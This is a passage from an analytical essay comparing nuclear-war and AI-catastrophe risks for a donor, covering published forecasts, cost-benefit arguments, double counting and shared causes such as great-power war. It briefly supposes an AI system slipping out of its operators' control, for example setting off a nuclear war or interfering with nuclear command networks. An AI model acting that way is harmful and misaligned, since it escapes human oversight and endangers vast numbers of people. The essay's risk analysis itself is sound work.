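| Long-run future | 0.004 points | 0.1 points | 4% |

The scale also determines how confident the donor must be that the programme's AI effect is real before preferring it to the specialist nuclear measure. The threshold was about 46% when both catastrophes counted as equal losses. For deaths worldwide it is 12.5%, because the specialist measure saves 5 million expected lives and the programme saves 4 million before any AI effect. It is 25% for Americans' willingness to pay and 1% for the long-run future. A donor who cares mainly about the long-run future should compare the programme with specialist AI measures, because nearly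 all of the programme's value on that scale comes from AI.

Present and future losses can also go on one scale, such as centuries of human life at today's population. Suppose the death of a quarter of humanity counts as losing a quarter of this century. In the constant-risk model that Thorstad (2022) extends in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the nuclear share is then about 12% if extinction risk stays at 20% per century and 4% if it stays at 0.1%. A common scale therefore requires a view about how long humanity will last.

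### Published estimates of the two risks

Forecasters have mostly asked different questions about the two risks. All the group figures below are medians.

| Source | Outcome | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |
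| Nuclear survey superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 1% | Not asked |
| Nuclear survey experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | Not asked |
| AI panel experts, 2026, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Not asked | 2% |
| AI panel experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Not asked | 10% |

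Ord's figures are personal judgements from *The Precipice*. The AI figure combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* found that range surprisingly confident for such a subject.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, so it ended just before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts gave much higher figures for both risks, but both groups thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, whereas Ord's ratio is 100. For an evaluator who needs only the ratio,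 the groups disagreed less than their separate figures suggest.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered. The audience at the Harvard event averaged 50.5% on a similar question, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend such events.

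The 2024 nuclear figures come from Open Nuclear Network (2024), which surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, who spent a median of nine hours on the two questionnaires. A sample of the American public gave a median of 10%. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* adds that respondents rated a multilateral crisis-communication mechanism as the most promising policy, ahead of a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This rating supports the nuclear half of the donor's programme, though the programme involves only two countries.

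At three workshops described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), experts and forecasters also estimated the chance of escalation in hypothetical crises. Such forecasts can show why experts disagree, but they don't give the probability that a crisis will happen.

*Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports estimates of existential risk from nuclear war ranging from 0.005% to 1% over the next 100 years. Its own guess is 0.01%. It puts the chance of a nuclear war of any size in that period at 20–50%, and the chance of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about one in ten. On these figures, about one in a thousand wars of that severity would be an existential catastrophe.

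The newest AI figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey held in May and June 2026. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. The pace of AI progress in 2026 makes the slow scenario look increasingly unlikely.

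Definitions of catastrophe vary enough to make some comparisons meaningless. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage and another of 10% of the world's population, about 80 times as many deaths. Experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but the outcomes they judged included financial losses and harms to privacy. Setting those results beside a 0.01% existential risk from nuclear war would compare different kinds of event.

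Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote odds of an AI catastrophe mean human extinction, while others include lesser disasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on these forecasts at all. An estimate such as 10% should indeed not be treated as a measurement, but a donor with one grant to make still has to compare the risks. The donor can at least check whether the choice stays the same across the range of published figures.

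### Grilo's estimate of six in a trillion

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a writer on the EA Forum, estimated that nuclear war has about a 6 in a trillion chance of causing human extinction in any given year. The superforecasters' figure for 2023 to 2050 works out about 600,000 times higher. Grilo first multiplied three probabilities:

- a 1.31% chance per year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, based on a public forecast of 29% by 2050
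- a 4.22% chance that the world then cannot produce enough food, from a simulation of how many weapons would explode, where they would land and how much soot would rise
- a one in a million chance that humanity then dies out

The product is about 5.5 in 10 billion. Grilo combined this with a much lower figure, about 6 in 100 trillion, based on the death tolls of past wars. The final estimate is their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together.

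The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest step. Grilo chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, but that gives the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, not in a year of worldwide famine after a nuclear war. Luke Oman, a co-author of a study of nuclear winter, guessed between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for a very severe case. The averaging method also matters, because giving the two estimates equal weight and taking their arithmetic mean, as expected-value calculations usually do, would make the result 47 times higher.

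A very low estimate is also sensitive to the chance that the model behind it is wrong. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the superforecasters' figure is right would alone raise the expected risk to about 600 times Grilo's estimate. Grilo accepts that readers should be sceptical of such small numbers, but replies that unknown factors could make the true risk lower as well as higher.

These objections don't make nuclear war a significant direct extinction risk. Grilo puts the yearly extinction risk from AI at 1 in 100,000, which is itself a guess and far below Ord's figure. Extinction from AI would still be about 180 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war if we replaced the one in a million with Oman's highest number and dropped the adjustment for past wars.

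Grilo concludes that donors who want to prevent extinction should fund AI work, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the right test for measures that reduce deaths from nuclear war. Of the nuclear measures Grilo considered, only lobbying to limit arsenals seemed likely to be more cost-effective than donations to the charities GiveWell recommends. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research had estimated that such lobbying was 5,250 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Grilo lowered that estimate to about 50 times, expecting that closer study would reduce it.

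Grilo's extinction estimate is tiny, but multiplying the first two probabilities behind it gives a 0.055% chance per year of a war that leaves the world short of food. Ord's estimate for full-scale nuclear war, 5% over a century, works out to almost the same yearly rate. The two events aren't identical, but people can disagree enormously about extinction while roughly agreeing about the chance of a war that could kill billions.

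### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade, from Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

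They propose a package of measures for the United States, including vaccine prototypes, more diplomacy with Russia and China, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction as follows:

1. At least five ninths of the population would die in a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
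2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US transport department uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit came after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year would leave $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. Also using the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate would make them over 20 times the cost.

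The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, which they defend by imagining 1,000 worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. In their cost breakdown, about 94% of the money would go on pandemics, with up to $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI, so the overall result doesn't show that the nuclear or AI spending is worthwhile by itself. But on their cautious assumptions, $10 billion of nuclear spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of global catastrophe by only about 0.0015 points.

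The donor's programme and the specialist nuclear measure would both pass this test even if each worked only a hundred-thousandth as well as the example assumes. Passing a cost-benefit test is a good reason for a government to spend more, but it doesn't help a donor choose between two measures that both pass.

Shulman and Thornley also recommend this approach to people who care most about the long-run future. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon vote it out. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much. They also say governments could still pay for refuges to help civilisation recover, if citizens wanted them.

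They also warn advocates against counting trillions of future people to calculate a low cost per life, then comparing that cost with the threshold a health department uses for patients alive today. That threshold reflects what citizens will pay for their own safety. Dual-risk measures make this mistake easy, because a supporter can value the nuclear effect in present lives and the AI effect in future ones, then add the two.

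### Indirect harm from nuclear war

Shulman replied to Grilo that most of the long-run harm from a nuclear war might come from its effects on the civilisation that survives, though he agreed that a war with today's arsenals is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. A war between Russia and NATO could wreck the economies and computer-chip supply of the democracies, leaving China to lead the development of powerful AI and perhaps make a dictatorship permanent. It could also lead states to release biological weapons. Arsenals may also grow again. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, noted that the world had over 70,000 nuclear weapons at the Cold War peak and could now afford many more.

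Grilo answered that civilisation would very probably recover from a collapse, whereas humans might never regain control from an AI system that had taken it. Grilo also argued that if the worry is permanent tyranny, studying and preventing it directly should be more effective than preventing wars, since most routes to it don't involve a major catastrophe. Grilo objected, too, to people in these debates turning to less understood dangers once analysis has lowered estimates of the better understood ones. In a comment on *Nuclear weapons safety and security career review*, Grilo argued that indirect effects should not change the ranking much. The comment quotes an 80,000 Hours estimate that the indirect existential risk was about ten times the direct one, but the direct risk is so small that the indirect risk would still be minute.

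That last argument works only if the indirect risk is a multiple of the direct one, and there is little reason to expect that. Whether a war leads to a worse political order has almost nothing to do with whether famine kills the last few thousand people. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war causing a permanent AI-backed regime this century were below 1 in 100 million. Grilo also puts the chance of a nuclear war that causes a global food shortage this century at around 4%. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one such war in 4 million would lead to a permanent AI-backed regime, which is a very confident estimate of something nobody can predict.

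The direction of the indirect effect is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours now guesses that knock-on effects are no more likely than direct ones to cause an existential catastrophe. After a nuclear war, survivors might be more careful with dangerous technology, and slower progress might give them more time to make AI safe. Shulman's argument depends on wars making the future worse on average, which seems plausible but is hard to quantify. Shulman also thinks that extra donations can usually do more good on other risks, and that a nuclear measure strong enough to compete on long-run grounds would look outstanding for the present lives it saved.

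### Entering indirect harm only once

If a nuclear war would make an AI catastrophe more likely, an evaluator can count that added risk as a nuclear loss or an AI loss, but not both. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe raises the chance that AI later destroys the long-run future by 5 percentage points. By reducing the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 0.2 points, the programme then also reduces AI risk by 0.01 points. If the estimate that AI risk falls from 10% to 9.9% covers every future, including those with a war, the 0.1-point fall already includes this 0.01.

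| Long-run loss prevented | Sorted by the catastrophe that ends the future | Sorted by the catastrophe that comes first | The two methods mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear column | 0.004 points | 0.014 points | 0.014 points |
| AI column | 0.100 points | 0.090 points | 0.100 points |
| Total | 0.104 points | 0.104 points | 0.114 points |

Either way of sorting gives the right total if the evaluator uses it for both columns. Using a different one for each column overstates the total by about 10%, or by almost half if each war raised AI risk by 25 points instead of 5. The error is therefore largest for people who think indirect harm is the main reason to prevent nuclear war.

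The evaluator also has to treat the specialist nuclear measure the same way. It lowers the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 0.25 points, so it also lowers AI risk, by 0.0125 points in this example. Crediting the programme with a safer AI transition but the specialist measure only with fewer direct deaths biases the comparison towards the programme.

Published forecasts can overlap in the same way without it being obvious. A nuclear war that began with an AI system's mistake would count in Open Nuclear Network's survey because nuclear weapons caused the deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI, but some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, so they may well have counted the same war. It is also unclear whether Ord's 10% for AI includes cases where AI undermines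 nuclear deterrence. Anyone adding a nuclear estimate to an AI estimate should first check where each forecaster counted such wars.

### A model that compared resilient foods with AI safety

In 2022 David Denkenberger and colleagues published a model that compared research on resilient foods with AI safety work on the long-run scale. People could produce these foods with little sunlight if soot from a nuclear war darkened the sky. The researchers concluded that the next dollar would probably do more good if spent on resilient foods research than on AI safety.

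The result depends heavily on how much of the long-run future a full-scale nuclear war would destroy, as applying different estimates to the crisis-communication programme shows. One version of the model put the average loss at 24%. The other, based partly on a poll of researchers who study global catastrophes, put it at 7%.

| Expected long-run loss from a nuclear catastrophe | Basis | Nuclear share of the programme's long-run value |
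|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Grilo, extinction after a global food shortage | 0.0002% |
| 0.1% | Implied by 80,000 Hours | 0.2% |
| 2% | Implied by Ord | 4% |
| 7% | Denkenberger and colleagues, poll version | 12% |
| 24% | Denkenberger and colleagues, other version | 32% |

Grilo, then a contractor for an organisation that promotes resilient foods, considered both 7% and 24% too high, but accepted that a war with thousands of weapons might significantly increase long-term extinction risk. Grilo also argued that the world could still grow enough food in most nuclear wars, so keeping trade and distribution working would save more lives than new kinds of food. In the most severe nuclear winters, new food production would matter more. Shulman would judge measures that protect poor neutral countries from nuclear winter mainly by the lives they save now.

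80,000 Hours lists an earlier figure from Denkenberger, 0.3% a year, as a probability of existential catastrophe. Denkenberger replied that the figure came from a poll and measured the expected reduction in humanity's long-term potential. That reduction includes lasting damage far short of an existential catastrophe, such as somewhat worse values built into future AI systems. An evaluator who uses this kind of figure for nuclear war has already counted some of the harm that comes through AI, and has to subtract that harm from the AI estimate.

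## How far the two risks share causes and move together

Nuclear and AI catastrophe are probably not independent, although the running example treats them that way, because both risks depend partly on relations between the great powers. If the risks share causes, one programme has a better chance of reducing both, but the survival formula needs a correction.

War between great powers is a risk factor because it makes several catastrophes more likely. Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, compares it to tobacco, which kills through many different diseases. In *#72*, a podcast interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord suggested measuring a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared, and guessed that ruling out great-power war for a century would remove about a tenth of the total. Ord put the total at one in six, so the reduction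 would be about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points, which is far more than the risk from asteroids.

Shares measured in this way can add up to more than 100%. For example, ruling out great-power war might also end most arms races, so ending arms races afterwards would achieve little more. Yet each factor gets a large share when an evaluator considers it alone.

Nuclear and AI catastrophe could be linked in several ways:

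- **A common cause.** A war between the United States and China could lead to a nuclear exchange and also push both countries to deploy unsafe AI.
- **One catastrophe brings on the other.** An AI system out of its operators' control might set off a nuclear war, or a nuclear war might leave the survivors less able to manage AI.
- **One catastrophe forestalls the other.** A nuclear war might destroy the chip factories that advanced AI depends on.

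Forestalling makes it less likely that both catastrophes happen, while the other links make it more likely. *Compound existential risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, gives an example of a longer chain, in which climate change raises international tensions, which then trigger an AI race.

### Rivalry and war between great powers

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare, describes three ways conflict between powerful states could affect the long-term future. Tension can make other dangers worse even if no war breaks out. A war can cause a catastrophe directly. A war that humanity survives can also change which countries and values dominate afterwards, which matters more if AI then makes the outcome permanent.

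History offers good evidence that tension between countries makes other dangers worse. The number of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the 1972 convention banning them. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in a dispute over Taiwan. None of these examples involves AI, so the claim that rivalry raises AI risk rests largely on analogy.

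Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. Over the past 500 years there have been about two such wars per century. At that rate, the world had only about a 20% chance of going 80 years without one, as it has since 1945. Nuclear deterrence, trade and democracy may have made these wars rarer, or the world may have been lucky. Clare estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war seriously damages the long-term future this century. That range covers only damage from the war itself, whereas Ord's 1.7 points also include harm from weaker cooperation on other risks.

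### Racing and poor communication

Rivalry between countries could raise AI risk by making them hurry AI development. Tse notes that wars usually speed up technological development and make governments more willing to take risks to get a technology first. India, for example, began a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. Countries competing over AI might similarly cut back on safety research. An AI race could also raise nuclear risk, because leaders who expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may strike before that happens.

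However, companies are racing as well as governments. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes a race that began among OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and spread in 2023 to the largest companies in the world. Even excellent relations between the United States and China would remove only part of the pressure to cut corners, because American companies would still have commercial reasons to do so.

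Poor communication between governments is another possible common cause. Near the peak of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error, and both sides sent up fighters. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy asking whether the flight was a provocation. The two leaders found it so hard to exchange messages during the crisis that they set up a direct line afterwards.

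AI could create equally ambiguous incidents. American and Chinese security experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warn of an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network or launching a military cyber operation. Either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A hotline could help a great deal then, but it would do much less to stop a company from building an AI system it couldn't control.

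### How a rapid AI takeoff could lead to nuclear war

Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very fast AI progress would itself make nuclear war more likely. In an AI takeoff, AI automates scientific and technological research, so new technologies, including weapons, arrive much faster. The argument draws on a well-known paper by the political scientist James Fearon on why rational governments fight. War is wasteful, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off, but Fearon gave three reasons why governments may fail to reach one.

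One reason is that governments can't always trust each other to keep a promise. Suppose two equally strong countries are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each expects to get 40 by fighting, so both would prefer an even split. Now suppose AI will soon make the first country strong enough to take everything. The second can still expect 40 if it fights today, but almost nothing if it waits. The first would gladly promise the second 50, but nothing would hold the first to that promise once it was stronger. An AI takeoff could create this problem for any government that falls behind. A similar problem arises if a new technology would soon let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons in a first strike.

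Governments also fight when they have secrets about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Faster progress would create more secrets. A country might believe it had a decisive new weapon but be unable to demonstrate it without giving rivals a chance to respond. Fearon's third reason is a dispute over something the two sides can't divide. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is rarely a major cause of war, but a dispute over whether anyone should build powerful AI at all might be an exception.

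Leaders can also start wars that are bad for their countries. During a takeoff, they would have to make decisions under stress about technologies that few people understood. A dictator who could rule with AI and no longer needed human supporters might worry less about how unpopular a nuclear war would be. National pride could make it harder for leaders to accept an agreement that required them to give up some sovereignty.

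Cotton-Barratt also considers what to expect without any theory of war. If a takeoff is as likely to multiply the yearly risk of nuclear war by ten as to divide it by ten, the average risk is about five times the present one. This result depends heavily on the assumed range. If the risk is equally likely to double or halve, the average is only 25% above the present risk.

AI might also make peace easier to keep. It could inspect weapons sites without revealing other secrets, help governments negotiate, or act as a referee that both sides trust. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to rise before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to use, but thinks developing them faster could shorten the dangerous period. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred rate general advances in AI as a fairly important potential source of nuclear risk,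 slightly above putting more AI into nuclear command systems. They call their ratings very rough guesses, and mostly leave out ways technology could lower the risk.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, making AI easier to control would not remove this source of nuclear risk, because rivals would have even more to fear from an AI system that did exactly what its government wanted. Slowing the takeoff could reduce both risks. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help but would be hard to achieve, and a temporary pause could backfire if progress were more explosive afterwards or if some countries kept working in secret. A well-timed pause could still be useful if leaders used it to reach a shared understanding of the situation.

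Cotton-Barratt has thought for some time about misaligned systems, permanent totalitarian rule and nuclear war, and is unsure which is the biggest AI-related risk. Anyone who shares that uncertainty should probably put the two risks closer together than the running example's 2% for nuclear and 10% for AI.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

For most of 2026, talks about nuclear weapons and talks about AI did not succeed or fail together, although we might expect them to if international tension drove both risks. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a bad year for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a successor. A conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without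 agreement, and France announced plans to enlarge its arsenal.

Talks about AI made more progress. Before the leaders' May summit, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) noted that the Trump administration was reportedly willing to discuss AI there. In September the two countries agreed on the AI incident channel and on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua. The White House also said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

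Perry World House suggests that the role of AI in nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI issues. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden set a precedent in 2024 when they agreed that humans, not AI, should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

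Nuclear talks picked up late in the year. In November, former senior American officials and experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In December, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported plans for talks among the three countries with the largest arsenals. But diplomacy is only a rough guide to danger, since governments may talk more because they are more worried.

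The subject of the AI talks also matters. Semafor reported that after the May summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their aim as keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would leave out export controls, and would send technical experts along with senior officials to avoid repeating a 2024 Geneva meeting that stalled. Such an exchange could reduce AI misuse without making war between the two countries any less likely.

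Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should get into the habit of talking before an emergency. That habit could help in a nuclear crisis as well as an AI one. Semafor reports that sceptics think the dialogue could backfire, and even some supporters are wary of trusting China.

### Why the link may be weak

Many routes to an AI catastrophe don't involve war. Developers could lose control of a system in peacetime because they misunderstood what it had learned in training. A treaty between the United States and China might give them more time to find the mistake, but they would still have to find it themselves.

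Nuclear war also has causes that AI risk doesn't share. Tse reports that experts see accidental use as one of the biggest nuclear dangers, and a faulty sensor has nothing to do with how a company trains AI. Accidents are still partly linked to rivalry, since leaders are more likely to interpret a false alarm as hostile when tensions are high, according to 80,000 Hours. Nuclear risk also comes from conflicts that better relations between Washington and Beijing might do little to prevent. In May 2025, for example, India and Pakistan fought for several days, and India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan.

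80,000 Hours guesses that about half of the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from escalation in a major conflict. If so, preventing great-power war would leave much of the nuclear risk in place.

Ord is sceptical of arguments that rely on two disasters happening together. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. For the combination to matter much, the disasters have to be strongly correlated or one has to make the other far more likely. Ord had trouble finding realistic numbers that gave a large combined risk, but was open to someone else finding them.

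### When reducing one risk increases the other

A nuclear war could delay AI by destroying data centres, chip factories and the economies that pay for them. Someone who expected AI to end humanity's future might therefore see an upside in a survivable nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt accepts that this is possible but doubts it, because most people and most technology would probably survive. He thinks the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, and so more inclined to rush towards powerful AI with less care. Survivors might instead be more cautious, and there is little evidence either way.

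Delay can also look like prevention if the evaluator considers only a fixed period. Suppose the period is 20 years and a nuclear war sets AI back by 30 years. The risk of an AI catastrophe during the period falls to zero, but the danger may only have been postponed.

Efforts to slow AI can prolong nuclear risk. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord distinguished state risks, which humanity should get past as fast as possible, from transition risks, which it should manage carefully. Nuclear weapons are mostly a state risk, since the danger continues for as long as countries have large arsenals. AI is mostly a transition risk. Suppose nuclear risk is 0.1% a year and safe advanced AI would end it. Delaying AI by five years would add about half a percentage point of nuclear risk, so the delay would have to cut AI risk by about the same amount to be worthwhile. If AI would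 do nothing to end the nuclear danger, delaying it would not add this risk.

Nuclear disarmament could have a similar drawback. Some researchers think that large arsenals make wars between great powers less likely but more destructive when they happen. If so, reducing arsenals could make a nuclear catastrophe less likely but great-power war more likely, and such a war might raise AI risk.

### A model with war as the common cause

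An invented model shows how much these links matter. Suppose the chance of a great-power war during the period is 20%, and the two catastrophes are independent conditional on whether a war happens.

| | With war | Without war | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of futures | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 0.5% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe | 20% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Both catastrophes | 1.6% | 0.04% | 0.35% |
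| Neither catastrophe | 73.6% | 92.04% | 88.35% |

The overall risks are still 2% and 10%, but both catastrophes now happen in 0.35% of futures instead of 0.2%. Because the catastrophes overlap more often, more futures have neither, and the chance of survival is 88.35%, slightly higher than the 88.2% for independent risks.

The survival formula needs one extra term. Let *w* be the chance of war, *d*₁ the amount by which war raises nuclear risk and *d*₂ the amount by which it raises AI risk. Then:

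survival = (1 − *N*)(1 − *A*) + *w*(1 − *w*)*d*₁*d*₂

In the model, the extra term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.075 × 0.125, or 0.15 percentage points. If war raised one risk and lowered the other, the term would be negative.

If a measure cuts the chance of war from 20% to 18%, nuclear risk falls from 2% to 1.85% and AI risk from 10% to 9.75%. These reductions add up to 0.40 percentage points, but the chance of survival rises by only 0.37 points. The formula for independent risks would give 0.38. The shared cause accounts for the remaining 0.01-point difference, because it makes a future saved from nuclear catastrophe slightly more likely to suffer an AI catastrophe anyway.

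This correction is tiny compared with the benefit of using one measure to act on a cause that both risks share. Ruling out war would remove three quarters of the nuclear risk and a quarter of the AI risk, yet the correlation between the two catastrophes is only about 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two rare events can therefore share an important cause even when they are weakly correlated.

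The model probably overstates the benefit of preventing war. In the model, ruling out war would raise the chance of survival by 3.7 percentage points, almost a third of the total risk. If war accounted for only a tenth of the total, as Ord guessed, cutting the chance of war from 20% to 18% would raise the chance of survival by about 0.12 points.

### Whether a measure acts on the shared cause

Two risks can have a common cause that a particular measure does nothing about. The table compares three measures in the model.

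| Measure | Change in nuclear risk | Change in AI risk | Change in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of war from 20% to 18% | −0.15 points | −0.25 points | +0.37 points |
| Cuts the chance that a war leads to nuclear catastrophe from 8% to 7% | −0.20 points | None | +0.16 points |
| Halves that chance from 8% to 4%, but raises the chance of war to 25% | −0.63 points | +0.63 points | −0.12 points |

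A hotline that stopped wars from escalating, but did not prevent them, would be like the measure in the second row. It would reduce nuclear risk by as much as the crisis-communication programme does in the running example, but would not affect AI risk. It would therefore deserve no credit for reducing AI risk, even though the two risks are correlated. The correlation makes the hotline slightly less valuable, since it would have added 0.18 points to survival if the risks were independent.

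The last row is an extreme version of the disarmament problem. Nuclear risk falls by almost a third, but the extra wars raise AI risk by the same number of points. Survival falls because more futures now contain at least one catastrophe. An evaluator who looked only at nuclear risk would rate this measure highly.

Even a measure that acts on the common cause may be a poor use of resources. Clare's best guess is that reducing the chance of great-power conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. About 13,000 people in the United States already work on the problem, by a rough estimate in the same profile, so the easiest opportunities may be gone.

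Suppose the same tenfold ratio applies to nuclear risk, so that war prevention is ten times as hard as the specialist nuclear measure. For $10 million, the specialist measure cuts nuclear risk by an eighth, which adds about 0.21 points to survival in this model if it works equally well with and without war. Cutting the chance of war by an eighth would add 0.46 points, but $10 million spent on war prevention would add only a tenth of that, or about 0.05 points. War prevention would do at least as well as the specialist measure only if it were no more than about 2.2 times as hard. Clare calls the tenfold figure very rough, so a donor with an unusually good opportunity to prevent a war shouldn't reject it on these grounds alone.

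Ord worries that the idea of risk factors could lead people away from neglected problems. Almost everything has some effect on war or international cooperation, so supporters of almost any popular cause could say that their cause reduces existential risk.

Evaluators can also mistake evidence that a risk is lower for something that lowered it. In the 2024 talk, Ord gives an example from climate change. Countries lowered the risk by emitting less carbon than people had feared. Scientists also found that extreme warming from a given amount of carbon was less likely than they had thought, but this finding lowered only the estimate of the risk.

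Suppose that forecasters reduce their estimate of the chance of war from 20% to 18% after the United States and China agree to a hotline. The two governments may have agreed to it because relations were already improving. In that case, most of the reduction would have happened without the hotline, and the evaluator should put that part in the baseline. Records of a hotline call that changed what one government was about to do would be much better evidence that the hotline itself reduces the risk.

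## How public health avoids counting the same saved life twice

Health planners often pay for several measures that would save some of the same children. A vaccine may prevent a case of diarrhoea that a clinic would otherwise have cured, and a mosquito net may protect a child who also takes preventive malaria medicine. Health researchers therefore account for this overlap in their models, and can compare the results with each year's deaths.

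### Applying each measure to the deaths that remain

The Lives Saved Tool, or LiST, is a free computer model that estimates how many lives a country could save by expanding about 70 health measures for mothers and children. Walker, Tam and Friberg (2013) explain in *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* that the model applies each measure only to the deaths left by the measures before it. Suppose 100 children would die of a disease, and each of two measures would prevent half of those deaths if used alone. The first measure prevents 50 deaths and the second prevents half of the remaining 50, so 25 children still die. An analyst who added the two effects would expect no deaths.

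Whichever measure the analyst enters first appears to save 50 lives and the other only 25, although they work equally well. The total is 75 in either order. Winfrey, McKinnon and Stover (2011), in *Methods used in the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)*, give the general formula:

total reduction = 1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂)(1 − *R*₃)…

Each *R* is the share of deaths from one cause that a measure would prevent by itself. In one example, a rotavirus vaccine would prevent 30.6% of diarrhoea deaths, oral rehydration salts 28.8% and zinc tablets 25%. These figures add up to 84.4%, but the three measures together would prevent 62.9%.

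LiST divides the credit by counting preventive measures before treatments. It splits credit among measures of the same kind in proportion to what each would achieve alone. The table compares this rule with counting treatments first.

| Deaths prevented per 100 diarrhoea deaths | Vaccine | Rehydration salts | Zinc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
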